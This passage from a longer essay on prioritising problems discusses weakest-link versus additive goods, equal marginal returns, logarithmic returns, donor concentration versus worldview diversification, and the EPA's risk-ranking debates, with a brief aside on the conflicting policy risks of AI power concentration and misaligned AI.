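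Weakest-link problems are the clearest case in which work on lesser problems is worthless while another remains, but they do not support working only on the worst problem. The part to improve is the one that limits the result, which may be something as minor as a shortage of lorries. The limiting part also changes as improvements are made. For example, once the lorries can carry the 5,000 doses that the cold store holds, adding more lorries achieves nothing until somebody enlarges the store.

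The weakest-link rule would count against the doctor only if restoring or protecting sight were worthless unless someone prevents nuclear war, but sight has value in every year without a war. The rule doesn't describe the chance of surviving several deadly risks either, because that chance is a product of probabilities, not a minimum.

Most real cases lie between a sum and a minimum. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest link as the extreme form of a "weaker-link" good, for which improving a strong part still helps, though less than improving a weak one. Smallpox eradication had features of both. Between 1967 and 1969, 17 of 21 countries in western and central Africa eliminated the disease, which saved lives there regardless of what happened in Asia. But nobody could safely stop vaccinating until the last country had finished. By 1974, India accounted for 86 per cent of the world's reported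 cases, and an extra team of vaccinators could do much more there than in Brazil, where transmission had ended.

Hirshleifer also compared voluntary contributions to a public good under the three rules. He found that undercontribution is less common or less severe under the weakest-link rule, and worse when only the best contribution counts. Someone responsible for the weakest link knows that nobody else can make up for it, while someone whose effort might be unnecessary is tempted to leave the work to others. He thought this helped explain why people are so unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their part.

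### Remedies that conflict

Two problems are also connected when a remedy for one makes the other worse. The malaria campaign relied on spraying DDT, which killed mosquitoes but also harmed other insects and the animals that fed on them. An official responsible only for malaria would have sprayed more than an official who was also responsible for wildlife. Similarly, treating river blindness can harm people who also carry Loa loa.

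Some proposals for managing advanced AI would reduce one danger but increase another. One fear is that a small group will use powerful AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Another is that developers will be unable to stop a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims they did not intend. Spreading the technology among many developers makes it harder for one group to dominate, but gives more people the chance to build a dangerous system. Putting all development under one authority would make careless developers easier to stop, but give that authority enormous power. Someone who considers only one of these dangers may therefore choose a policy that increases the other.

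Even when two remedies conflict, others may not. Slowing the development of the most powerful systems might reduce both dangers, depending on who enforced the slowdown. Health workers can test people for Loa loa before giving them ivermectin. When two problems are connected in this way, it is more useful to compare policies that affect both than to rank the problems, because a ranking doesn't show which policies are safe.

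### Testing a pair of problems

The following questions can help establish how independent two problems are. They work best with particular measures in mind, because "health" and "peace" are too broad to have clear connections.

1. **If someone solved A tomorrow, would B be smaller or easier to solve?** Ask the same question with A and B reversed, since the answers may differ. Then ask it for next year and for 30 years from now. Smallpox eradication had little effect on security in 1980, but the end of vaccination matters more now.

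2. **If nobody ever solved B, how much of the good from solving A would remain?** The answer depends on when the good arrives. A cataract operation that restores someone's sight next week is nearly as valuable in a dangerous world as in a safe one. A seed bank meant for the twenty-fifth century is not.

3. **What would these people and this money do otherwise?** The answer should name an employer, a budget or a programme. If the doctor would otherwise treat malaria, then malaria is the relevant comparison. A donor who is equally willing to fund either problem has no independence of resources to appeal to.

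4. **If A improved a little and B stayed the same, would the final result improve?** If it would not, B is a bottleneck, and effort should go there until something else becomes the limit. If it would improve by less than usual, the two are weaker links and both may deserve some effort.

5. **Would the best remedy for A make B worse?** This requires looking at the remedy in detail. Two problems with unrelated causes can still have conflicting remedies.

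River blindness and nuclear war pass most of these tests, which supports the doctor. Solving either would do little to solve the other in the near future, except that preventing a war would also prevent the damage it would do to her programme. Most of the benefit to her patients arrives within their lifetimes, her skills would be hard to use in arms control, and ivermectin does not make war more likely. Only the donors' money could easily be moved from one problem to the other. But river blindness and Loa loa fail several of the tests, although they look much closer in size. Programmes against the two diseases compete for some of the same health workers, and reducing Loa loa would make ivermectin safer to give.

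## How to divide effort when benefits add up

River blindness and nuclear war are close enough to independent that it is reasonable to start by measuring the good done on each and adding the two. A goal measured by such a sum is called an additive objective. The sum is only an approximation, because a large enough catastrophe would cancel the good done elsewhere, and in that case a product describes the goal better. But a sum fits many pairs of problems well, and it gives a clear answer to how much of a limited budget each should receive.

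### Equal marginal returns

Suppose a government divides a budget between a larger problem and a smaller one. If the last dollar spent on the larger problem does more good than the last dollar spent on the smaller, moving a dollar from the smaller to the larger raises the total benefit. With diminishing returns, each move narrows the gap, because the last dollar does less good on the larger problem as its funding grows and more good on the smaller as its funding shrinks. Moving money stops helping when the last dollar does equal good on both.

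Suppose x units of effort go to the larger problem and y to the smaller, producing benefits A(x) and B(y). The total benefit, A(x) + B(y), is greatest where the marginal benefits are equal, A′(x) = B′(y). This applies only if both problems receive some effort. If the first unit spent on a problem would do less good than the last unit spent elsewhere, that problem should get nothing.

Calculating the best division requires a formula for the good done on each problem. Suppose x units of effort on the larger problem do 9 ln x of good and y units on the smaller do ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of effort on a problem then adds a fixed amount of good, which is nine times as great for the larger problem. The marginal benefits, 9/x and 1/y, are equal when x is nine times y, so the best division of 100 units is 90 to the larger problem and 10 to the smaller.

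The weights 9 and 1 reflect how much good doubling the effort on each problem would do, so they depend on tractability as well as size. A problem a hundred times as large as another but a tenth as tractable would have only ten times the weight.

| Units on the larger problem | Units on the smaller problem | Good per extra unit on the larger | Good per extra unit on the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
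| 50 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

When 99 units already go to the larger problem and 1 to the smaller, a little extra money does 11 times as much good on the smaller problem as on the larger. For a whole extra unit, the ratio is about 7.7, because returns on the smaller problem fall noticeably over that unit. The doctor's defenders would be right that the next unit should go to the smaller problem, though the questioner would be right that the larger one deserves nine tenths of the total. If the money were split equally, the next unit should go to the larger problem, as the questioner says.

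But the logarithmic curve overstates the case for spreading. Its marginal benefit grows without limit as spending approaches zero, which implies that every problem should get some money. In fact the first unit does only a finite amount of good. Suppose the curves are instead 9 ln(1 + x/10) and ln(1 + y/10), which are nearly straight at first and nearly logarithmic later. The smaller problem should then get nothing until the larger one has 80 units. If there are 100 units to spend, the smaller problem should get 2 instead of 10. So with the same two problems, a poor society might do best to concentrate its spending and a richer one to divide it.

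When returns are constant, the whole budget should go to the problem with the highest marginal benefit, which need not be the worst problem. Suppose that $1 million spent on a mild disease always gains 500 healthy years, while $1 million spent on a far more destructive disease always gains only 50, because its one treatment is very expensive. All the money should then go to the mild disease until no patients remain, and only after that to the destructive one.

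### Whether returns are logarithmic

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed logarithmic returns as a first approximation for areas that contain many different problems, such as a field of research or a programme of lobbying. He starts with a single problem and assumes that a certain amount of work would solve it and that anything less would achieve nothing. If nobody knows even roughly how much work that is, he suggests treating every doubling of effort as equally likely to be the one that solves it.

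For example, suppose a proof could take anywhere from 1 to 1,024 years of work, and success is equally likely in each of the ten doublings in that range. Before anyone starts, the second year has a 10 per cent chance of bringing success, and so do the last 512 years put together. Failure improves the later odds somewhat, because it rules out the easy cases, but over most of the range each further year is less likely to bring success than the one before.

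A field with many problems also has roughly logarithmic returns if their difficulties vary widely and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. Suppose it has as many hundred-hour problems as ten-hour ones. Solving all the hundred-hour problems takes ten times as much work and does about the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt shows that returns are still roughly logarithmic when researchers can't tell which problems are easy. He modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. The marginal return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the return after 200 units, compared with a fifth on a logarithmic curve. The argument also requires that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, which may not be true in some fields.

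The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive at best. If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, progress should be steady. Cotton-Barratt notes that new drug approvals in the United States have accumulated at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing resources, though he concedes that this may have other causes. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already inferred logarithmic returns from a similar pattern in major scientific discoveries. But a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt also cites, found a logarithmic pattern only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number, which means returns diminished more slowly.

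The best division of effort depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. If x units of effort on the larger problem do 9√x of good and y units on the smaller do √y, the best split is 81 to 1, or about 99 of every 100 units on the larger problem. An allocation that looks badly lopsided under logarithmic returns is then almost ideal, so anyone who claims that the world neglects small problems needs some idea of how fast returns diminish on the large ones.

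Cotton-Barratt intends the logarithm for problems that people need to solve only once. He contrasts these with repetitive tasks of predictable cost, such as giving a laptop to every child. Handing out ivermectin is more like handing out laptops. Its returns probably stay nearly constant while similar villages remain, then fall when only remote villages or areas with Loa loa are left. Finding a safe way to treat people who carry Loa loa is a research problem, so the logarithm may suit it better.

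Cotton-Barratt conjectures that people who know how valuable it would be to solve each of several problems, but not how hard, should divide their effort among them in proportion to the benefits. This resembles the 90 to 10 split above. He offers no proof, and the rule is no longer appealing once there is good evidence that one problem is much harder than another.

### Why a donor can concentrate while a society spreads

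In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that most people who give to several charities should pick one. He imagined a donor who plans to give $100 to CARE, which fights hunger and poverty, and another $100 to the American Cancer Society the next day. If she cares only about the recipients, her first gift implies that she thinks $100 does more good at CARE. That gift barely reduces world hunger, so CARE should still be the better choice the next day. Landsburg asked whether she would skip CARE if she heard that a stranger had just given it $100. If she wouldn't, it is hard to see why giving her own $100 should make her switch charities.

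When gifts of a, b and c to three charities are small, a linear approximation gives their total benefit as a times the first charity's marginal benefit, plus b times the second's, plus c times the third's. If a + b + c is fixed, this sum is greatest when everything goes to the charity with the highest marginal benefit. The approximation fails when a gift is large enough to change the marginal benefits. In the 99 to 1 example, if each unit is $1 million, the smaller problem stays the better use of money until it has received another $10 million. That limit matters for a government but not for a donor with $1,000.

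Econlib (2008) summarises the argument by noting that unless you are very rich and very generous, your gifts won't turn the world's most important cause into the second most important. "Most important" has to mean the cause where another dollar does the most good. Otherwise, the argument would imply that every small donor should give to the worst problem even if nobody could do anything about it.

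Together, such donors can still spread their money across charities. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes people giving to a charity that treats parasitic worms until it has no room for more funding, then to one that distributes mosquito nets, and so on down the list. This works if donors can see what others have given. If 20,000 people follow the same advice at the same time and each give $1,000 to the smaller problem, they will overshoot the $10 million by another $10 million.

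Some donors split their gifts to avoid the risk of achieving nothing, much as investors hold many different shares because losing everything would ruin them. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends some forms of risk aversion as rational. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that risk aversion may be acceptable when people choose for themselves, but that they should maximise expected welfare when the welfare of others is at stake. He concludes, much as Landsburg does, that one charity is best in simple cases, and that the most persuasive reasons for giving to several apply to large grant-making institutions.

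Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues add in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that a donor who is averse to risk in her own impact can make the world worse. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take an independent 50 per cent chance of saving three. If they all gamble, they will save about 1,500 people, and almost certainly more than the 1,000 they would save if they all chose certainty. By choosing certainty, each donor avoids the risk that her own gift saves no one, but about 500 more people die. Across all the donors, most of the risk cancels out only because the gambles are independent. If they all depended on the same uncertain theory, none of it would cancel out, and someone averse to risk in the total number of lives saved could reasonably choose certainty.

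Other critics question Landsburg's assumptions about donors. Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objects that the total a person gives is not fixed. Someone who sponsors a friend's marathon may still give just as much to CARE. *Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) points out that giving to a charity implies that it is worthy, not that it is worthier than every other. This is a fair reply to Landsburg's suggestion that people who split their gifts care mainly about their own satisfaction, but it doesn't affect his arithmetic, which applies to anyone who wants to do the most good with a given sum.

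The economist Clair Null argues that donors motivated by "warm glow", the pleasure of giving, or by risk aversion can divide their money inefficiently among charities, because they are considering something other than how much good they can expect their next dollar to do. Splitting can even do harm if the gifts are tiny. *Give to multiple charities?* (2013) describes an elderly man who sent $3 cheques to 75 charities. Processing each cheque cost more than $3, so his $225 left his favourite organisations worse off.

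### Comparative advantage

A sum of money does the same good whoever gives it, but the good done by an hour of labour depends on the worker. Suppose there is one vacancy in a river blindness programme and one in arms control, and the only candidates are a doctor and a policy analyst. The table shows how much good each would do in a year in each job, in invented units.

| | River blindness | Arms control |
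|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 8 | 12 |
| Analyst | 2 | 10 |

The doctor would be better than the analyst at either job, and she would do more good in arms control than in river blindness. But if she takes the arms control job, the analyst has to treat river blindness, and together they achieve 12 + 2 = 14 units of good. If they swap jobs, the doctor achieves 8 and the analyst 10, for a total of 18. The doctor has a comparative advantage in river blindness because she gives up only 1.5 units of good in arms control for each unit she does there, while the analyst would give up 5.

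This reasoning depends on vacancies being scarce. If arms control had room for both of them, they would do the most good by both working there, for a total of 22. The doctor therefore needs to know how well she would do the job and who would fill it if she turned it down.

People who want to make a difference personally can miss this. Greaves and her co-authors imagine Abdullah and Jacinta passing a pond where a child is in danger of drowning, with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta wants to be the one who saves the child and jumps in first. They observe that her preference isn't purely benevolent, because the child would be better off if she let Abdullah go. A doctor who left a village programme so that she could say she worked on humanity's greatest danger would make the same mistake if a better arms negotiator was ready to take the job.

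### Spreading across values

The calculations so far assume that everyone agrees on how much good each unit of effort does. Large foundations often have to choose without such agreement. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, gives the example of chickens. Some people think chickens hardly matter compared with humans, while others would count a chicken as at least 1 to 10 per cent as important. Since farms keep billions of chickens, someone who holds the second view may think improving their lives is a better use of money than almost anything else.

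Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. It divides its money among several worldviews, sets of debatable beliefs that each favour a different kind of giving. Open Philanthropy argued that dividing money this way maximises expected value under assumptions including that several worldviews are highly plausible and that returns would diminish strongly if all the money went to one of them. *Worldview Diversification* rejects the investor's reason for spreading money, which is to reduce risk, because a foundation that does no good suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy.

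Diminishing returns give a donor reason to divide her money between causes, but uncertainty alone does not. If she has 60 per cent confidence in a worldview, she can count its benefits at 60 per cent of their face value, and with constant returns she should still put everything wherever the discounted figure is highest. *Worldview Diversification*, from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funds, suggests that giving ten times as much to one area might accomplish only twice as much good. The additional money would then do a ninth as much good per dollar as the original money, so it would be better spent on a cause that started out only a quarter as promising. Good Ventures also values having staff who know many causes, because its advisers sometimes change their minds about which are best.

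One critic doubts that returns diminish fast enough to explain what Open Philanthropy does. According to *How Should a Large Donor Prioritize Cause Areas*, Open Philanthropy's own estimate for one criminal justice project implies that campaigns against battery cages are a thousand times as cost-effective. Funding both would be justified only if the marginal value of money spent on animals fell a thousandfold. If returns are logarithmic, spending on animals would have to rise a thousandfold for that to happen. This objection is strong if one accepts the estimate, but the estimate depends on how much a chicken matters, and the worldviews differ on that.

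Open Philanthropy has increasingly relied on a different justification. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing the capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, partly according to how credible each one is and how much is at stake if it is true. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* goes further and suggests that some moral frameworks can't be compared on a single scale. It admits that this view is philosophically controversial and that the resulting allocation won't maximise impact by any single standard. Without a common scale, the rule of equal marginal returns can guide spending within the buckets but can't determine their sizes.

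Fixed buckets can also waste money by everyone's standards. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that they miss Pareto improvements, changes that benefit at least one party and harm none. Suppose $1 million buys three units of good for animals this year but only one next year, while for humans it buys one unit this year and three next year. If each bucket spends $1 million a year, each achieves four units in total. If the human bucket lends its $1 million to the animal bucket this year and is repaid next year, each achieves six. Sempere acknowledges that he knows little about how Open Philanthropy works internally and that its scheme is probably more sophisticated than the one he criticises. Fixing the flaw also doesn't require abandoning worldview diversification, because the buckets only need to trade with each other.

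### Looking where the light is

When benefits add up, work on many different problems can do good, even while a worse one remains. People who choose tractable problems can seem like the drunk in an old joke, who dropped his keys across the road but searches under a street lamp because the light is better there. They differ from him because he is looking for only one set of keys, which is not under the lamp, so his search is useless.

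The joke does apply to people who confuse a problem that is easy to measure with one that is easy to solve. Nobody can count the wars that diplomats prevent, so a funder that supports only work with countable results will underestimate the marginal benefit of diplomacy. Applying the equal-returns rule to that biased estimate will give the wrong answer. The joke also applies to someone who sets out to prevent nuclear war but spends her time on whichever part of the subject produces the neatest data.

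In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming of Bell Labs argued for considering tractability when choosing problems. He said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have brought a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He explained, "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack." Hamming used "important" to cover tractability as well as the value of a solution. In the same talk he recalled asking colleagues why they weren't working on the important problems in their fields, so he was not recommending easy work.

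Nuclear war passes Hamming's test because there are known ways to attack the problem: governments have negotiated limits on weapons before. It is much less clear what one more person would add. Calling a large problem hopeless is a stronger claim than it sounds. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10 per cent of it. If another problem is a hundred times less tractable and returns are logarithmic, even a thousandfold increase in effort, about ten doublings, would solve only 1 per cent of it. Progress may be that slow on teleportation, but it is hard to believe that it would be on most dangers that people create themselves.

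Whether it is worth looking for a way to make progress on a problem depends on why its tractability is low. Sometimes it is low because the outcome is already beyond anyone's influence. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* compares two campaigns for a bill in a city council, each with even odds of success. In one, the councillors are undecided, and campaigning could persuade them. In the other, the mayor has probably already decided, and most of the council will follow him, but the campaigner doesn't know what he decided. More research might reveal the mayor's position without giving her any way to change it.

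In other cases, a problem can be addressed, but only with a great deal of money. Early in 2020, increasing the budget for a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of protecting the world, whereas an increase from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. A small donor can help with such a problem mainly by persuading others to contribute.

The case for funding research is strongest when few people have studied a problem and others would pay to solve it if they knew how. Suppose a foundation can always gain 100 healthy years for $1 million by treating a familiar disease. A second disease has no treatment, but a $1 million research project has a 2 per cent chance of finding one that would gain 1,000 healthy years per $1 million. If the foundation would then move $20 million to the new treatment, success would gain an extra 900 healthy years per $1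 million, or 18,000 in total. The expected gain is 2 per cent of that, or 360 healthy years, well above the 100 the foundation gives up to pay for the research. If only $5 million could move, the expected gain would be 90 healthy years, and the research would not be worth its cost.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, says one reason for large donors to spread their money is that a grant can teach them which causes deserve more. Individuals need fewer resources to look for a way to approach a problem. Hamming said that most great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 important problems that they don't yet know how to approach, work on other things, and drop everything when a new idea bears on one of them.

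## Putting the worst first in American environmental regulation

In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to rank the environmental problems it dealt with by the harm each was doing. Its leaders then spent several years arguing that such rankings should guide the agency's work. The episode is a useful test of ranking by harm because the problems were real, the staff knew them well, and many critics proposed alternatives.

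Until then, EPA had mostly taken on problems as they caught the public's attention. In EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), William Reilly, then head of the agency, compared its approach to the video game Space Invaders, because the agency fired at each threat as it appeared. Congress passed a separate law for each threat and seldom indicated which mattered most. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987), Morgenstern complained that the agency had more duties than it could afford, and that nobody accepted work on a more important problem as an excuse for missing a goal.

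### How EPA made its rankings

The first ranking was EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). According to *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review by the agency's Science Advisory Board of outside experts, about 75 senior EPA managers and staff compared 31 problems. The staff ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials, and did not try to combine the four rankings.

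Morgenstern, who directed EPA's Office of Policy Analysis, explains that the staff considered only the risk that remained under existing controls. They also ignored how easily or cheaply anyone could reduce each risk, whether people had accepted it voluntarily, and the benefits of the activity that caused it.

The cancer group started from existing estimates and filled the gaps with its own judgement. The table shows some of its results.

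| Cancer rank | Problem | Estimated US cancers per year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Workers' exposure to chemicals | About 250 | Four substances, out of more than 20,000 |
| 1 (tied) | Radon gas in homes | 5,000 to 20,000 | Exposure within homes |
| 3 | Pesticide residues on food | About 6,000 | Seven pesticides, extrapolated to 200 |
| 8 | Inactive hazardous waste sites | Just over 1,000 | Six chemicals at 35 sites, extrapolated to about 25,000 sites |
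| 13 | Active hazardous waste sites | Probably under 100 | No national estimate |
| 26 | Oil spills | None given | Judgement that exposure is brief |

Workers' exposure tied with radon at the top of the list, even though its estimate was at least 20 times lower. The group reasoned that workers encounter thousands of substances that the estimate left out. That is sensible, but the ranking therefore depended on a guess about unmeasured risks.

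The ranking also depended on the kind of harm. Global warming ranked in the lowest category for cancer risk, because it has little to do with cancer. When the Science Advisory Board reviewed the rankings, it placed climate change among the four greatest ecological risks, along with habitat destruction, species loss and the thinning of the ozone layer. Mark Harwell, who worked on the review, writes in EPA Journal that the reviewers judged each kind of damage by its extent, its severity and how long an ecosystem would take to recover. By these standards oil spills were a low risk, because ecosystems usually recover from them. The Board's high risks to human health were outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water.

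### Spending and public concern

These rankings did not match what the government was doing. The GAO, Congress's auditor, noted that hazardous waste sites received extensive attention and federal money although EPA's staff considered them a relatively low risk. Indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the staff considered greater risks, received far less. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion. In a 1990 poll by the Roper Organization, 67 per cent of Americans called active hazardous waste sites a "very serious" problem, while indoor air pollution came near the bottom of a list of 29 problems.

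Some of this concern followed the news. The share of people who called oil spills very serious rose from 38 per cent in 1988 to 60 per cent in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Answers also depended on wording. Roper found that 51 per cent considered "solid waste created by people's litter and trash" very serious, but only 31 per cent did when asked about "non-hazardous waste sites", which is much the same problem.

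However, the mismatch does not prove that the money was going to the wrong problems. The staff counted only the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because EPA was already spending heavily on it. Cutting that spending might have moved it back up the list.

Federal spending was also a poor measure of society's effort. Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, points out that the government paid to clean up many abandoned waste sites, then tried to recover the cost from the firms responsible. For air pollution, it mostly wrote rules and left companies to pay for the controls. With private spending included, the country spent far more on clean air than on abandoned waste.

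The public may also have cared about something other than the number of cancers. The philosopher Mark Sagoff observed in EPA Journal that lightning killed more than 200 Americans between 1987 and 1989, while terrorists killed none in the United States. People still worried more about terrorism because, in his view, it offends their moral intuitions and shows contempt for the principles that civil life rests on. Similarly, radon seeps out of the ground, whereas a waste dump often leaks because somebody was negligent. That difference is a good reason to punish negligence, but it doesn't settle how many more deaths from radon a country should accept to do so.

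### The debate over "worst first"

Reilly welcomed the Science Advisory Board's review and called for a national debate on using risk to set priorities. He thought comparing risks would help EPA tell "heart attacks from indigestion". Steve Symms, a Republican senator, agreed that EPA should tackle the highest risk first, and compared this to paying off the loan with the highest interest rate.

Symms's advice about loans is sound, but it supports working first where the marginal benefit is highest, not where the risk is largest. The interest rate is what a borrower saves on each dollar repaid, so it corresponds to the marginal benefit of work on a problem, while the size of the loan corresponds to the size of the risk. Someone who owes $100,000 at 3 per cent and $1,000 at 20 per cent should repay the smaller loan first.

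Lawrie Mott, of the environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, feared that EPA would practise triage, attending to a few problems at the top of the list and neglecting the rest. She wanted the country to find enough money to address them all. More money would help, but EPA would still have to decide how to use it. John Graham, who directed a centre for risk analysis at Harvard, replied to this kind of argument that the public had not given the agency unlimited money.

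Two other objections are harder to answer. Bernard Goldstein, a risk scientist, argued that risk assessment measures hazards that already exist, while the most valuable work stops hazards from arising. For example, the Ames test shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, so manufacturers can abandon a dangerous product before anyone is exposed. A ranking of present risks leaves out the harm this prevents, so an agency that followed the ranking might neglect the research needed to develop similar tests.

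Adam Finkel, of the research institute Resources for the Future, objected to the false precision of risk comparisons. One scientist had calculated that a natural toxin in peanut butter was 18 times as dangerous as a pesticide residue in apple juice. When Finkel allowed for some of the uncertainty, he could say with 90 per cent confidence only that the peanut butter was between 30 times less dangerous and 300 times more dangerous. He estimated a one in three chance that the apple juice was worse. If a ranking of two well-studied foods is this uncertain, a ranking of 31 broad problems can be reliable only where the differences are very large.

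### The alternatives proposed at Annapolis

In November 1992, Resources for the Future brought supporters and critics of EPA's approach together at a conference in Annapolis, Maryland. Finkel and Dominic Golding edited the conference papers into a book, *Worst Things First?* (1994).

The biologist Barry Commoner argued for preventing pollution instead of ranking it. He thought the great successes of environmental policy came from ending the use of a pollutant, such as lead in petrol or the insecticide DDT, and that devices for trapping a factory's pollution achieved much less. EPA's cancer ranking offers some support for this. It lists the solvent tetrachloroethylene under workers' exposure, indoor air pollution and inactive waste sites. A substitute could reduce all three risks at once, but readers can't see this from a list that treats them as separate problems.

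The sociologist Robert Bullard argued for environmental justice. He had found that landfills and incinerators in Houston were mostly in Black neighbourhoods, and he said that poor and minority communities across the country faced more pollution and had weaker legal protection. He wanted the law to treat protection from pollution as everyone's right, make polluters prove that their activities were safe, and direct resources to the places with the heaviest burdens.

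A national ranking can easily miss such places. EPA based its cancer ranking mainly on total cases, which is one of several senses of "worst". It noted where some individuals faced very high risks, but did not estimate how many people faced them. A waste site could therefore be the worst problem in one town and barely affect the national list. Bullard's proposal still requires a ranking, because someone has to identify the places with the heaviest burdens.

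Nicholas Ashford, who studied technology and law, proposed looking for industries where strict regulation would force firms to invent safer processes. Like Commoner, he started from what people could change rather than from the size of the harm.

### The largest risks and the best opportunities

EPA's rankings showed where most of the harm was, but not where a dollar would prevent the most harm, which the agency also needed to know. Al Alm, a former deputy head of EPA, explained in EPA Journal that a moderately high risk may be cheap to reduce, while a higher one may be expensive or impossible to do much about. Paul Deisler, a retired oil company official, wrote that a list of programmes ranked by risk "is not a priority list".

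The staff who made the first ranking knew this, and EPA warned readers not to treat the cancer ranking as a list of priorities for regulation, because it had not considered the cost of reducing each risk or how far regulation could reduce it. Morgenstern adds that leaving these questions out made the project more manageable and "less threatening to participants". Managers could apparently accept a low ranking more calmly if it did not directly threaten their budgets.

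The Science Advisory Board was less careful to distinguish the most serious risks from the best opportunities to reduce risk. In EPA's summary of the review, the Board's first recommendation is to look for the best opportunities to reduce risk, and its fifth is to direct money, where the law allows, to the problems that pose the most serious risks. The equal-returns rule for dividing a budget supports the first recommendation, but it supports the fifth only when the most serious risks are also the cheapest to reduce.

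Driesen identifies another confusion, between the order in which a government takes up problems and how strictly it regulates each one. A government can get either one right and the other wrong, for example by tackling problems in the ideal order but making every rule too weak. Critics such as Stephen Breyer and Cass Sunstein had argued that regulators set poor priorities because some rules cost far more than others for each life they saved. Driesen replies that these cost differences are evidence about strictness and reveal little about whether the government chose the right problems or took them in the right order.

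The distinction matters because most of the money belongs to private companies. If the government relaxes an expensive rule for car makers, they may raise their profits or cut their prices, but they won't spend the savings on vaccinating children. The argument for moving effort between problems assumes that this is possible, and here it often isn't. Driesen also thinks it's reasonable for companies to pay for the harm they cause, even when someone else could save a life more cheaply.

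His argument leaves room for some kinds of reallocation. Congress could relax one rule and tighten another so that the total cost stayed the same and more people lived, although different companies would pay. If voters will tolerate only a limited total cost, an expensive rule could also make it harder to pass a better one. And the EPA can move its own staff and budget between problems, at least where the law permits.

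### Sixty thousand lives

In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham made the best-known estimate of what such reallocation could achieve. They studied 185 measures, including medical treatments, safety rules and pollution controls, and estimated what each would cost, how many deaths it would prevent, and how far the United States had already put it into effect. The existing measures cost $21.4 billion and prevented about 56,700 deaths a year. Tengs and Graham found that spending the same money on the combination of measures that saved the most lives would prevent about 60,200 more deaths each year. The average cost of saving a life would fall from roughly $377,000 to $183,000.

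The gain is so large because costs varied enormously between measures. In an earlier survey of more than 500 measures, Tengs, Graham and their colleagues found that medical measures cost a median of $19,000 per year of life saved, while controls on toxic substances cost a median of $2.8 million.

Tengs and Graham ranked measures by lives saved per dollar, regardless of the size of the problem each one addressed. Their result therefore supports choosing the measures that save the most lives for the money, and it counts against a worst-first rule wherever the worst problem is expensive to reduce. People who wanted EPA to put the worst risks first could still cite the 60,200 deaths as proof that poor priorities kill people.

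The law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected to how politicians and scholars used such figures. In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), she examined a widely cited table in which John Morrall, a government economist, listed rules that seemed to cost huge sums for each life saved. According to Driesen, she found that some of the rules never took effect and that Morrall often replaced the agencies' estimates of the benefits with his own. Morrall also discounted future lives at 10 per cent a year. At that rate, preventing a death 20 years from now counts as saving about 0.15 of a life, so a rule against a slow-acting carcinogen appears almost seven times as expensive per life saved.

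Heinzerling later made a similar complaint about the use of Tengs and Graham's work. Most of the environmental measures in their data had never taken effect, so they were not using money that could have saved lives elsewhere. She also objected that a count of deaths prevented leaves out illness and damage to nature. The Science Advisory Board had wanted EPA to take ecological damage as seriously as harm to health.

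The first of these objections does not undermine the estimate of 60,200 lives, because Tengs and Graham counted spending only on measures in force. But the estimate does not show that environmental regulation was causing those deaths, or that Congress could have moved the money, since much of it belonged to hospitals, patients and private firms. It is best read as an estimate of how much good a single planner could do with complete control of the $21.4 billion.

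### Whether EPA tested a worst-first rule

EPA never fully put its rankings into practice. Henry Habicht, Reilly's deputy, wrote in EPA Journal that the rankings had influenced the agency's plans and its budget request for 1992. But Congress controlled the budget, and the GAO found that a dozen or so environmental laws left the agency little room to choose its priorities. So nobody learned whether a government that tackled the largest risks first would save more lives than one that followed public opinion.

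The episode is stronger evidence that ranking problems is difficult. A group of well-informed people took about a year to produce a rough ranking for each of four kinds of harm. They could not combine the four rankings without deciding how much a forest is worth compared with a human life. They still had to find out what could be done about each problem, and at what cost. Anyone who ranks problems as different as river blindness and nuclear war faces the same difficulties with much less data.

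The evidence bears less directly on extinction, because most of EPA's problems did limited harm and solving one was worth much the same whether or not anyone solved the others. The Science Advisory Board made an exception for damage that is widespread and slow to reverse, such as climate change. It thought such problems should rank high even when the data were incomplete, and it compared the cost of reducing them to an insurance premium. Counts of present cancers and tables of lives saved per dollar omit the value of that insurance, which is greatest when the disaster would also destroy what all the other programmes had achieved.

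## How to divide effort when one catastrophe cancels the rest

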